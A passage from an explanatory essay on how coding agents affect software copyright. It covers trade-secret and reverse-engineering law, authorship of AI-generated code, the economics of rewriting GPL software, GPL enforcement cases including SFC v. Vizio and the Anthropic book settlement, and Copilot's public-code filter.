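The leak of Claude Code is a closer case. The same statute can reach someone who uses a secret while knowing that it got out by accident or mistake, and Jin knew that the source had leaked that way. But information that is widely known is no longer a secret. In 2004 a California appeals court set aside an order against a man who had posted code for decrypting DVDs, because the information had by then spread so widely online. Anthropic's quick takedown might help it argue that it had tried to contain the leak, but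 the argument would be difficult with thousands of copies in circulation. Once the source was out, Anthropic was in roughly the same position as an open-source project, with copyright as its main defence and code that anybody could give to an agent.

A user agreement can forbid reverse engineering that trade-secret law allows. Most commercial software comes with such a ban, and in 2003 a US appeals court enforced one against a rival that could otherwise have legally studied the product. SAS won its $79 million partly on this ground after losing on copyright. An agreement binds only those who accept it, so it may not apply to someone who works purely from public documents and other people's screenshots. If Thomas's complaint about cancellation fees came from his own subscription, he probably saw more of Adobe's programs than that.

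Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. The lock can be encryption, a licence check or a console's copy protection. An owner may claim $200 to $2,500 for each act, and a person who violates the section wilfully for profit can go to prison. An exception covers someone who has the right to use a program and breaks the lock solely to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it.

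The games company Blizzard combined these last two defences against a volunteer project. It ran a free service, Battle.net, where its customers played against each other. Volunteers who disliked the service studied how the games communicated with it and wrote an open-source substitute, bnetd. Unlike Battle.net, bnetd did not check that each copy of a game was genuine, so people with pirated copies could use it. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the volunteers had broken both Blizzard's user agreements and section 1201. The exception did not protect them, because their server made infringement possible.

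Published source code has none of these protections. Publishing it ends its secrecy, and with that its trade-secret protection. A public repository has no access controls to circumvent. A copyleft licence could in theory forbid reading the code in order to replace it, but it would then no longer be an open-source licence. Chardet's developers could not have brought any of the claims that Blizzard won.

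### The European right to decompile

European owners have less freedom to block reverse engineering by contract. The EU's software directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program to work out its underlying ideas, and World Programming relied on that right against SAS. The directive also permits decompilation, but only by someone who has the right to use the program, needs the information to make an independently written program work with others, and cannot readily get it elsewhere. They may decompile only the parts needed for that purpose. A clause in a user agreement that takes away either right is void.

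A developer may use information obtained by decompiling only for interoperability, and may not use it to make a program whose expression is substantially similar to the original's. The new program may still compete with the old one. A European developer could decompile the part of Photoshop that writes an undocumented file format so that another editor can open the files, but could not give an agent the whole program and ask for a replacement. The right would not normally cover a matching decompilation either, because that reproduces the old game and does not create an independent program. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors in it, which might help a hobbyist who wants to fix a bug in an abandoned game.

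### Whether copyright is failing everyone

Some observers conclude from these cases that the complaint about asymmetry is mistaken, because AI also weakens protection for proprietary software. After the chardet rewrite, Walled Culture predicted that the same thing would happen to proprietary software, and it now argues that AI makes copyright in commercial programs effectively moot as well. It cites REA, a free tool that lets an agent examine an application without its source code, explain how a feature works and build a version for the user's own project. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that engineers keep telling him software sold by subscription is "dying as a business model." In its account of the leak, heise online argues that keeping source code secret probably no longer protects anyone's software.

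The claim about copyright goes too far. It has become cheaper to write a program that does what Photoshop does, but copyright never prohibited that. A company can still sue someone who copies its code, and an owner would have a strong claim over at least one kind of conduct in the three cases, matching decompilation. REA also shows how loosely the term "clean-room" is now used. If the same agent inspects a program's machine code and writes the replacement, there is no separation between reader and writer.

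Reed Smith advises companies to look beyond copyright to trade secrets, patents, contracts and technical safeguards. The law firm sells such services, but its advice fits the cases. AI companies can also restrict how their models are used, as Anthropic has done for recreating games with Claude, though Walled Culture expects people to turn to downloadable Chinese models instead.

The four defences are not equally effective. Secrecy fails once a company makes a mistake, and a user agreement does little against someone who never signed it. None of them stops a patient agent from imitating what a program visibly does, which is why ArtCraft is still available. Moving the important parts of a program onto private servers protects them better, and many companies had done so before coding agents existed. A GPL author who did the same would hide the code from the users the licence is meant to serve.

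## What an open-source licence is worth when rewriting is cheap

Open-source developers publish their source code, so copyright is usually their only means of holding anyone to a licence. Coding agents weaken that protection because the code they write may have no copyright owner, and because a user who dislikes a licence can now have the program rewritten, sometimes for less than it would cost to comply.

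### Who owns code that an agent wrote

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture he said his Creativity Machine had made on its own. He named the machine as the author, and the Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The justices can still take up the rule in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

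Thaler's defeat leaves open whether a person who builds and uses a machine can be the author of its output. He also made that argument, but the judges did not consider it because he had waived it before the Copyright Office. Most programmers who work with an agent would make a version of the same argument.

Two months earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) had rejected the simplest version of the claim, that prompts alone can make someone an author. It concluded that prompts convey ideas but leave their expression to the system. As an example, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the newspaper. The breed, the pose and the human hand with which the cat held the paper all came from Gemini. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. The Office compared revising a prompt to rolling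 the dice again. The hours a person spends on revision do not matter, because American copyright depends on originality rather than effort.

The scholars Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree. They told the Copyright Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception. A case in a federal court in Colorado raises this question. Jason Allen wants the court to overturn the Office's refusal to register a prize-winning state fair picture that he made by prompting Midjourney at length. The Office asked for judgment in its favour in January 2026, in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the case was still open in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

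Even if Allen wins, programmers may gain less than artists, because a long prompt for a picture can describe how the picture should look, while a long prompt for a program mostly describes what the program should do. Copyright does not cover behaviour, and even tests strict enough to fix a program's behaviour exactly can leave the agent to write every line. The Office cites a 1989 software case in which an appeals court held that a customer who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than someone who supplies the disk.

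### How much human work is enough

A programmer who does more than prompt is more likely to own copyright in the code. If she writes a program herself and asks an agent to find the errors, her copyright is unaffected. If she asks the agent to translate her own code into another language, she owns whatever part of her expression is still recognisable in the result. She can also own changes she makes to generated code, if they are creative enough.

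The most useful precedent for software is the US Copyright Office's decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kris Kashtanova wrote and illustrated with Midjourney. The Office refused protection for the individual pictures but accepted that Kashtanova owned the text and the selection and arrangement of words and images. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, applies this to programs. A developer who designs a program's structure and decides how its modules fit together can own that arrangement, even if an agent wrote every module. The guide therefore advises developers to do the structuring themselves.

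On this view most serious software will have some copyright, since few people ship a large program from a single prompt. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the human-author rule to have little practical effect. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) also doubts the popular belief that AI output never has copyright. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has put his company's share at roughly 80%. If none of that code had an owner, Guadamuz writes, one of the world's most profitable industries would be in the public domain. This is a good reason to expect judges and legislators to look for a way round the problem, but it does not settle which lines of a program a developer owns today.

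Copyright in generated code also depends on the country. British law gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it, though no court has yet applied this to a language model. Ukraine has a separate right for such output, which the lawful user of the AI system can hold. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised a man as the author of an image he had made with more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. A German court has refused copyright in three generated logos but said that repeated prompting might sometimes be enough. A developer could own the copyright in a generated program in Britain but not in the United States.

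### A licence notice on code without an owner

If a program has no copyright, nobody needs a licence to copy it, and FOSS Force (2026) and the FSFE conclude that no open-source licence can apply to it. A developer can still put an MIT or GPL notice on the files, but anyone may delete it. A developer who chose MIT loses little more than credit, while one who chose the GPL also loses the power to require others to share their source code, which was the reason for choosing it.

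Suppose two developers have an agent write the same program from the same short prompt. One publishes it under the GPL. The other keeps the source on a private server and sells subscriptions. Neither has a copyright, so any company can put the first developer's program into a closed product despite the GPL. Outsiders cannot copy the second developer's source unless it leaks, and that developer can also bind customers by contract.

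Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are already documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. An open-source project can keep the same records but cannot keep its code secret. This is the clearest case so far of a rule that applies equally to everyone but disadvantages copyleft developers more.

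The rule does less damage to projects that people have already written. If an agent adds a function to a large GPL program, a company that wants the whole program must still follow the GPL because people wrote the rest, though it could copy the generated function alone without doing so. As agents write more of the program, the owners' copyright increasingly covers only the arrangement of the code, and that protection is thin. A rival could take the functions and arrange them differently. Under the *Altai* test, a court would also disregard any part of the arrangement that efficiency dictates.

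In practice it is hard to take only the unprotected lines, because outsiders can seldom tell which ones those are. The FSFE calls it next to impossible to determine whether a person or a model wrote a given line. Yet it also supports the Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendation that contributors record in the project's history which AI system they used and how. Such records help maintainers make decisions and would help an owner prove human authorship in court, but others can use them to find functions that may be free to take. Hiding AI use therefore protects the licence better in the short run, though the FSFE warns that it can cause serious legal trouble later. Anyone registering the copyright must also disclose any substantial generated material.

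### When a user rewrites instead of complying

Whether a user is better off rewriting a program, even one with a fully valid licence, comes down to an inequality:

W + T + M + p × L < C

Here W, T and M are the costs of writing, testing and maintaining the replacement. L is the cost of a lawsuit, including any damages, and p is the chance of having to pay it. C is the cost of the cheapest lawful alternative, which might be following the licence or buying an exception to it. Agents have mainly reduced W.

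The table shows three cases over five years. The figures are invented, and are based on a company that uses agents to write the code and pays $1,000 a day for a programmer's time.

| | Small GPL library | Large GPL program | Library with a paid exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (W) | $2,500 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Testing (T) | $5,000 | $2,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Maintenance (M) | $5,000 | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
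| Expected legal cost (p × L) | 2% of $300,000 = $6,000 | 5% of $3,000,000 = $150,000 | 10% of $500,000 = $50,000 |
| Total for a rewrite | $18,500 | $7,350,000 | $230,000 |
| Cheapest alternative (C) | $50,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Better choice | rewrite | comply | rewrite |

The small library has about 4,000 lines, like the new chardet. The company wants to use it in a closed product, but the GPL would require publishing that product's source, which the company estimates would cost it $50,000 in lost advantage. If a programmer needed 60 days to rewrite the library by hand, that would cost $76,000, so complying would be cheaper. Rewriting it with an agent would save the company more than $30,000 compared with complying.

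The threat of a lawsuit is now the largest cost of the small rewrite, but it would change the company's decision only if the company thought it had more than a 12.5% chance of paying the full $300,000. A volunteer who has never sued anyone is unlikely to convince it of that, especially if the rewrite copies nothing. If the library were under the MIT licence, compliance would mean adding a notice to a file, and hardly anyone would spend $18,500 to avoid that. Cheap rewriting therefore threatens strong copyleft far more than permissive licences.

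For the large program, writing the code is less than 3% of the cost of a rewrite. Most of the rest goes on finding out whether millions of lines behave correctly and on fixing them for years without the original project's contributors. The company could instead publish its own changes, at perhaps $100,000 a year. Even with an agent writing the code, the company would have to cut testing and maintenance costs by about 98% before a rewrite became cheaper than publishing. Agents that also test and maintain software will lower those costs, but they are far from achieving that reduction in this example.

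Size protects the program less if a company needs only a small part of it. If the company needed 3% of the functions, and rewriting them cost 3% as much as rewriting the whole program, it would spend $216,000. Adding the legal risk brings the total to $366,000, which is less than the cost of complying. A company whose closed product depends on the program might also value keeping its own code secret at far more than $500,000.

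The third case is a business that releases a library under the GPL and sells exceptions at $50,000 a year. Its legal threat is more credible than a volunteer's because it owns all the code and can show a court its price list. Even so, a customer saves $20,000 over five years by rewriting the library. The business could keep that customer by lowering the price to just under $46,000 a year. If agents halved the cost of writing, testing and maintenance, the highest price it could charge would fall to $28,000 a year. With 200 customers, its income would drop from $10 million a year to at most $5.6 million.

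If one customer published its rewrite, the others would only need to test it, and the seller would have to compete with a free copy. Owners who earn money from copyleft are better placed to sue than volunteers, but they also have more income to lose.

### What agents do to the people who maintain the code

Most maintainers never sold licence exceptions, but many earn some income from the attention their projects attract. People who read a library's documentation may hire its author, sponsor the project or buy a paid product built on it. An AI agent can cut off that income even when it obeys the licence and uses the original library rather than a rewrite, because the agent's user may never read the documentation.

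Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of this problem. In the model, developers pay to write a package before they know how good it will be, and then publish it if the expected reward covers the cost of sharing. Each user picks a package and decides whether to use it directly or through an agent. The share of use that goes through agents is

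v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is how productive agents are compared with direct use, and θ is how readily users switch between the two. If agents are exactly as productive, ζ is 1 and half of all use goes through them. The researchers put θ at 3 or 4, so a modest improvement in agents beyond that point moves a large share of users.

In the model, agents make existing packages easier to build on, which lowers the cost of writing new ones. But they also reduce the maintainers' reward, which the researchers assume is proportional to direct use. At v = 70%, development becomes about 12% cheaper, while the reward per user falls by 70%. The number of developers falls unless the reward stays at or above (1 − v)^0.1 of its old level, which allows a drop of about 11%.

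With the paper's preferred values, the formulas give 70% fewer published packages and 74% fewer developers. Users would be about 36% worse off, despite having better tools. If only professional developers used agents and everyone else still visited the projects, the number of developers would instead rise by about 16% and the average package would improve.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption about rewards. The researchers cite a 2024 survey which estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time, and a company does not stop paying its engineers because fewer people read the documentation. They calculate that about 84% of the reward would have to come from such sources to maintain the supply of packages. They also had no direct estimate of how easily users swap one package for another, so they borrowed one from a study of video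 games. The model gives good reason to think that projects funded by attention are in trouble, but its estimate of how many packages would disappear is much less reliable.

The evidence is less complete than the theory. The best-designed study that Koren and colleagues cite, del Rio-Chanona et al. (2024), compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months.

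The evidence on income comes largely from one project, Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but in January 2026 its creator reported that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Nobody has separated the effect of AI agents from other causes, but falling traffic alongside rising downloads is what one would expect if agents were reading the documentation for people. Agents can use Tailwind without breaking its MIT licence, so stricter enforcement would not bring the revenue back.

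Daniotti and colleagues (2025) studied 170,000 developers on GitHub and found that adopting AI was associated with a 3.6% rise in their quarterly code contributions. But more contributions can mean more work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, estimated that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI output, which volunteers had to read before they could reject it.

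Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with the developers whose packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. The companies can already see which packages an agent imports. But an agent that rewrites a package doesn't import it, so the package's developer would receive nothing. Having to pay for imports but not rewrites would also give the companies a small new reason to make their agents prefer rewriting.

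### Rewriting proprietary software

Cheap rewriting also helps people who want to leave proprietary software. They avoid a subscription fee, and one volunteer can do the work for everybody, as Brandon Thomas tried to do with ArtCraft, his free replacement for Adobe's programs. Some open-source developers may think this is a good exchange for weaker licences, because copyleft was always a means of giving people software they could use, study and change. If an AI agent can build people a free version of almost anything, they have less need of a licence that forces companies to share.

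The law professor Clark Asay argues in *Artificial Code* (2026) that generated code undermines the legal basis of open source and makes other kinds of intellectual property more attractive. If developers stop publishing, AI systems could lose the material that made them good at programming. So far there is no shortage of public code, since uploads to public GitHub repositories are still rising. But many of those uploads may be generated programs that nobody else uses, so the rise does not show whether people are still publishing the careful libraries that Asay thinks progress depends on.

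An open-source rewrite is also hard to keep open. In the United States, Adobe could copy any part of ArtCraft that no human authored and improve it inside Photoshop without publishing any of the resulting code.

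## Who can afford to enforce a copyright

A company that breaks the GPL, or has an AI agent rewrite a GPL program to escape it, has to guess whether anyone will sue. In the United States, whether anyone sues depends heavily on the copyright owner's money and on paperwork the owner should have filed before the dispute began. The same rules apply to publishers and volunteer projects, but publishers can satisfy them much more easily.

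### Registration

The owner of an American work cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to register it. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that filing an application is not enough. This obstacle is small, since the standard online fee was $65 under the Office's 2020 schedule and an owner can pay several hundred dollars more for a quick decision. Foreign works are exempt.

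A court can award statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if the copyright owner registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the work. The owner does not have to prove a loss to receive statutory damages, which range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The number of copies does not affect the amount, so a company that ships a million televisions containing one copied program owes a single award.

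A book publisher typically registers each title around the time it comes out, and after some years it holds thousands of separate registrations. A GPL project may release a new version every few weeks, and often nobody is responsible for registering it. The project is also likely to count as one work, however many people wrote it, because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work.

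The timing of registration is a particular problem with AI models. Courts generally treat a defendant's continuing infringement as having begun with its first infringing act. If an AI company unlawfully copied an unregistered program in 2023, registering the program now would probably not make statutory damages available against that company. It could still make them available against another company that publishes the model's output next year.

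### Proving who owns the code

Only someone who owns an exclusive right in a work can sue for infringing it. A publisher normally gets such a right through its contract with the author. If the registration certificate is issued within five years of publication, the copyright is presumed valid. Contributors to a GPL project usually keep the copyright in what they wrote, so each can sue only over their own lines and nobody can sue over the whole project.

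Christoph Hellwig, a longstanding developer of the Linux kernel, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015, with the Software Freedom Conservancy's support, for combining kernel code with its closed product. The court dismissed the case in 2016 because he had not shown precisely which of the copied lines were his and qualified for copyright protection. He lost his appeal in 2019, and the judges never decided whether VMware had broken the kernel's licence, the GPL. VMware said it would remove the code anyway.

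The Free Software Foundation avoids the problem for some of its programs by asking contributors to sign their copyrights over to it. One owner can then register and sue, but contributors have to trust that owner, who could also change the licence.

### What a lawsuit costs

Surveys by the American Intellectual Property Law Association have for years put the median cost of taking even a small copyright case through trial in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Class actions cost far more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case over pirated books that settled before trial, the authors' lawyers had worked 22,490 hours by December 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Their time, including the work they still expected to do, came to $27.1 million, and they had spent another $2.6 million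 on expenses such as experts and document handling.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, probably the most active American enforcer of the GPL, works on a smaller scale. The charity raised $250,007 and a further $25,646 in a fundraising drive, according to a banner above *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026), a January post by its policy fellow. It is using part of the money to hire a full-time litigator. At the average hourly rate in the *Bartz* case, about $790, the whole sum would pay for roughly 350 hours.

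An owner without money can look for a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings, but the likely award has to be large enough to attract one. Since 2022, owners have also been able to use the Copyright Claims Board, which is cheaper than federal court and can award up to $30,000 per case. However, defendants can opt out, and the Board cannot order them to stop infringing unless they agree, so it cannot force a company to comply with the GPL.

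### Proving a loss

An owner who registered too late can still claim actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. A publisher can support its claim with sales figures and past licence fees. The owner of a free program has neither, unless they also sell commercial licences, as Artifex did with Ghostscript.

The small French company Entr'ouvert was in Artifex's position. It owns a login library called Lasso, which it publishes under the GPL, and it also sells commercial licences at set prices. Orange, a much larger telecoms company, used Lasso in a government web portal without following the GPL. In February 2024, after more than ten years of litigation, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered Orange to pay about €650,000.

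### What a lawsuit is worth to each side

The value of a lawsuit to the owner is roughly

q × (D + F) − K

where q is the chance of winning, D is the damages, F is the part of the lawyers' fees that a court would make the loser repay, and K is the owner's own cost. The defendant expects to lose q × (D + F) plus its own costs. The table gives both results for three invented cases. Each side has an even chance of winning and spends $300,000, and no defendant recovers its fees.

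| | Publisher, 100 registered books | GPL library, registered in time | GPL library, registered late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages (D) | 100 × $10,000 = $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Fees repaid (F) | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |
| Owner's expected result | gain of $300,000 | loss of $185,000 | loss of $297,500 |
| Defendant's expected cost | $900,000 | $415,000 | $302,500 |

The publisher can credibly threaten to sue, and any settlement between $300,000 and $900,000 leaves both sides better off than a trial. A defendant sued by either GPL project would also lose money, but it can ignore the project's demand letter because it knows the project would lose money by suing. Registering on time helps the project considerably, but not enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

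The publisher's advantage comes from having many works. Under the same assumptions, it needs 40 registered books to break even. A novelist with one book is no better off than the registered GPL project.

The calculation leaves out court orders to stop infringing, which can matter more than damages. A manufacturer that had to withdraw a product in the middle of a sales season might lose millions, and an owner who registers a copyright late can still ask for such an order. This is a GPL project's best threat, provided that someone will pay its lawyers or they will work for free.

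### The Anthropic settlement

A class action makes small claims more practical to pursue by combining them. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. He then let three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, represent other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded. In August 2025, before trial, the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

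In September Alsup postponed approving the deal because he feared that the lawyers would force it "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. He gave preliminary approval later that month. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

A book qualified only if it met several conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.
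- It had an ISBN, the book trade's standard number, or an ASIN, which is Amazon's equivalent.
- Its owner had registered it within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.
- It appeared on an agreed list of 482,460 works.

The registration deadlines largely follow the statute. An owner who met them could claim statutory damages and rely on the certificate as evidence, so the judge did not have to examine half a million books one by one. Under statutory damages, the minimum award against Anthropic would have been about $362 million, at $750 a book, and a jury that found wilful infringement could have awarded as much as $72 billion, at $150,000 a book.

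The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, four times the ordinary minimum. After lawyers' fees and administrative costs, roughly $2,850 remains for each listed book, which the author and publisher divide according to their contract or an agreed default. Unclaimed money may raise that figure. By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the books. The lawyers first asked for $300 million, lowered that to $187.5 million, and received $101.6 million. That is about $210 a book, less than any lawyer would have charged an author to sue Anthropic.

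Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site nevertheless gave the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, at about 70% of each award.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, about 14 for every book on the list. Duplicates and books without an ISBN presumably explain part of the gap, but some owners were certainly excluded because they had not registered in time, and several of them objected. Martínez-Olguín answered that people outside the class could not object and that they kept their claims. That is true, but most of them are in much the same position as the owner of the late-registered GPL library, in that they may sue Anthropic individually, at their own expense, for whatever loss they can prove.

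The excluded owners were not all small. Several Italian publishing houses, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the list, and it refused on the same grounds it applied to everyone else. An American who self-published an ebook could qualify if she had registered it. The settlement is therefore evidence against the idea that only corporations get paid, but it supports the narrower complaint that the money went to people whose industry routinely registers its work. Open-source programmers don't routinely register theirs. The lawyers could find the owners because the Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details.

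The settlement also offers little guidance on laundering. Anthropic stated that the two pirate collections were not in the training data of any of its commercially released models. Owners gave up their claims over past copying, including for training, but kept any claim over Claude's outputs. Because the parties settled, the case sets no precedent for other AI companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out.

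### Who gets paid without suing

Large rights holders, including the news and music companies that the Copyright Alliance cited in its New York brief, have also sold licences to AI companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its parent, News Corp, had made a 2024 agreement with OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* made a licensing deal with Amazon while suing OpenAI.

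Some individuals have been able to share in these deals through a publisher. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of certain nonfiction books $2,500 each, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year training licence, and authors could refuse.

Communities have done worse, even where somebody paid for their work. Programmers license their Stack Overflow answers under a Creative Commons licence with a copyleft condition. In 2024 the company that runs the site made agreements with Google and OpenAI, and the programmers received nothing. When some of them tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, the company restored the text and suspended accounts. Reddit also sells access to its users' posts, to Google for a reported $60 million a year. These buyers were paying for reliable access to a large, current collection, and the platform controls that access regardless of who owns the copyright.

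The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, sells access too, though anyone may copy Wikipedia for free. Google has been a customer since 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its other customers. They pay for a fast and dependable feed. An open-source project could in principle sell a similar feed, but its code is usually on GitHub, where it is already easy to download.

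No open-source software project appears to have sold a training licence for its code. Open-source licences already grant most permissions, a project with many copyright owners has nobody who can sign for all of them, and AI companies have little reason to fear a lawsuit from an open-source project.

### How people have enforced the GPL

Most disputes over open-source licences end without a lawsuit, usually because an advocacy group resolves them with the company, as the law firm Proskauer noted in 2021. The first American suit over the GPL came in September 2007, when two developers of BusyBox, a set of small command-line tools found in many routers and televisions, sued Monsoon Multimedia, which made video devices. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish its source code, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum.

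Further BusyBox suits followed. Most ended similarly, but one produced a judgment. In 2010 a federal judge in New York ordered Westinghouse Digital, a television maker that had stopped defending itself, to stop distributing BusyBox and to pay $90,000 in damages for wilful infringement and about $48,000 in lawyers' fees. The developer who sued had registered his copyright. The case shows that a GPL author can win when the work has one identifiable owner and the legal help is free, but that winning brings in little money, since $90,000 was a large award for a single work.

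Enforcers ask for source code because the GPL requires companies to provide it. If a company could pay damages and keep its changes secret, the GPL would become an ordinary paid licence with later payment. Patrick McHardy, who had contributed to the Linux kernel's networking code, enforced the licence for profit. He pursued dozens of companies in Germany, got them to sign promises with penalty clauses, and demanded money when they violated the licence again. Other kernel developers condemned him. The Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation had published principles in 2015 that put compliance before financial gain, partly because companies that fear a trap may avoid GPL software.

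### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

The Conservancy's current case tests whether a customer can enforce the GPL without owning any of the code. In 2018 it bought a Vizio television, which runs on Linux, and asked for the source code. According to LWN's *SFC files suit against Vizio over GPL violations* (2021), Vizio stopped answering in January 2020, and the Conservancy sued in October 2021. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* counts six failed submissions of source code.

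The Conservancy treats the GPL as a contract between Vizio and the developers of Linux that also benefits people who buy Vizio's televisions. A buyer who can sue on that contract does not need a registration, a list of contributors or proof of lost sales. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that this was a copyright claim, the argument that defeated most of the Copilot programmers' state-law claims. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the promise to hand over source code went beyond copyright law, and sent the case back to the state court in Orange County, California.

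Later rulings have been mixed. In early December 2025, Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio had a duty to provide the code, according to FOSS Force. On 23 December she held that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software or to keep the device working afterwards. The Software Freedom Conservancy says this ruling is irrelevant because the group never argued otherwise, and that buyers are still owed the scripts used to install the software.

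Most recently, in February 2026, Leal sent the main question to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that she found it unsettled whether buyers have a right to demand source code, partly because the evidence about what the licence's drafters intended was disputed. The Conservancy also argues that a menu on the television offered the source code and that one of its employees accepted the offer. The parties disagree about when that happened and who made the request.

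The trial date has slipped repeatedly. Kühn writes that Leal cancelled the January 2026 date about an hour before a pretrial hearing. The trial was then set for August, and the Software Freedom Conservancy now lists it for late 2026. The charity has spent more than five years in court with Vizio, which Walmart now owns. *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a 2026 talk, put Walmart's value at $938 billion.

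In its complaint against Vizio, the Conservancy asks for the source code but no money. This suits its aims and may also be the only practical remedy. Baker Botts doubts that a charity concerned with open-source principles could easily prove damages, but notes that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

A win for the Conservancy against Vizio would help device owners more than authors whose code ends up in a model. Vizio knew it was shipping Linux and, in the Conservancy's view, accepted the licence by doing so. Someone who buys a program containing GPL code reproduced by a model would have to discover the code and then show that a seller who had never seen the licence had accepted it.

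### Whether broader copyright would help

Many critics of laundering want stronger copyright, such as a rule that AI companies must get permission to train. Michael Weinberg, who runs a centre on innovation law at New York University, warned against this approach in *If GitHub Copilot Is A Copyright Problem, Perhaps The Problem Is Copyright*, a 2022 post on his blog that Techdirt republished. He thought that using copyright against the collection of training data could distort the law and fail to address people's actual concern, in this case the health of open-source communities.

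Owners with large registered catalogues collect most of the money copyright brings in, so a broader right would mostly benefit them. If Congress tripled every damages award in the table above, the publisher's expected gain would rise from $300,000 to $1.3 million, while the registered GPL project's expected loss would shrink only from $185,000 to $155,000. A permission rule would also favour the AI companies that can afford to buy licences. The novelist Cory Doctorow compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, because the publishers and platforms that artists depend on will take it.

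Copyleft developers have a good reason to keep copyright because, as one Techdirt reader pointed out, licences with conditions depend on it. Without an enforceable right, a project can't require a manufacturer to release source code. The Software Freedom Conservancy credits the GPL with making possible OpenWrt, a free system that lets people add features such as ad-blocking to their routers. If programmers gave up copyright to weaken Disney, they would lose the power to set such conditions, while Adobe and Microsoft could still rely on secrecy, contracts and private servers.

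The two arguments are largely compatible, because the Doctorow objection is mainly about the size of the right and the copyleft reply is about having one that can be enforced. Cheaper enforcement would do more for communities than larger awards. If the registered GPL project had a 90% chance of winning a case over a clear violation, and courts repaid all of its legal costs when it won, it would on average come within $3,000 of breaking even on the existing $30,000 award. American judges can already order full repayment but don't have to, and a project that registered too late isn't eligible for it.

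## The rules that AI companies and platforms apply themselves

A copyright owner who cannot afford a lawsuit may not need one if an AI company stops its product from copying the work. Several companies have added such safeguards. The owner pays nothing for them but has no say in how they work, and the company can change them at any time.

### Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub first let developers block suggestions that match public code in June 2022, the month it released Copilot to the public. The filter stopped any suggestion in which at least 150 characters matched, ignoring whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub later added a second setting, called code referencing, under which Copilot shows the matching suggestion and tells the developer where else the code appears.

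GitHub Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. If the developer or their employer has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards any suggestion that matches. Otherwise, when the developer accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot logs the addresses of the files that contain the same code and the name of the licence, if it finds one. GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions match.

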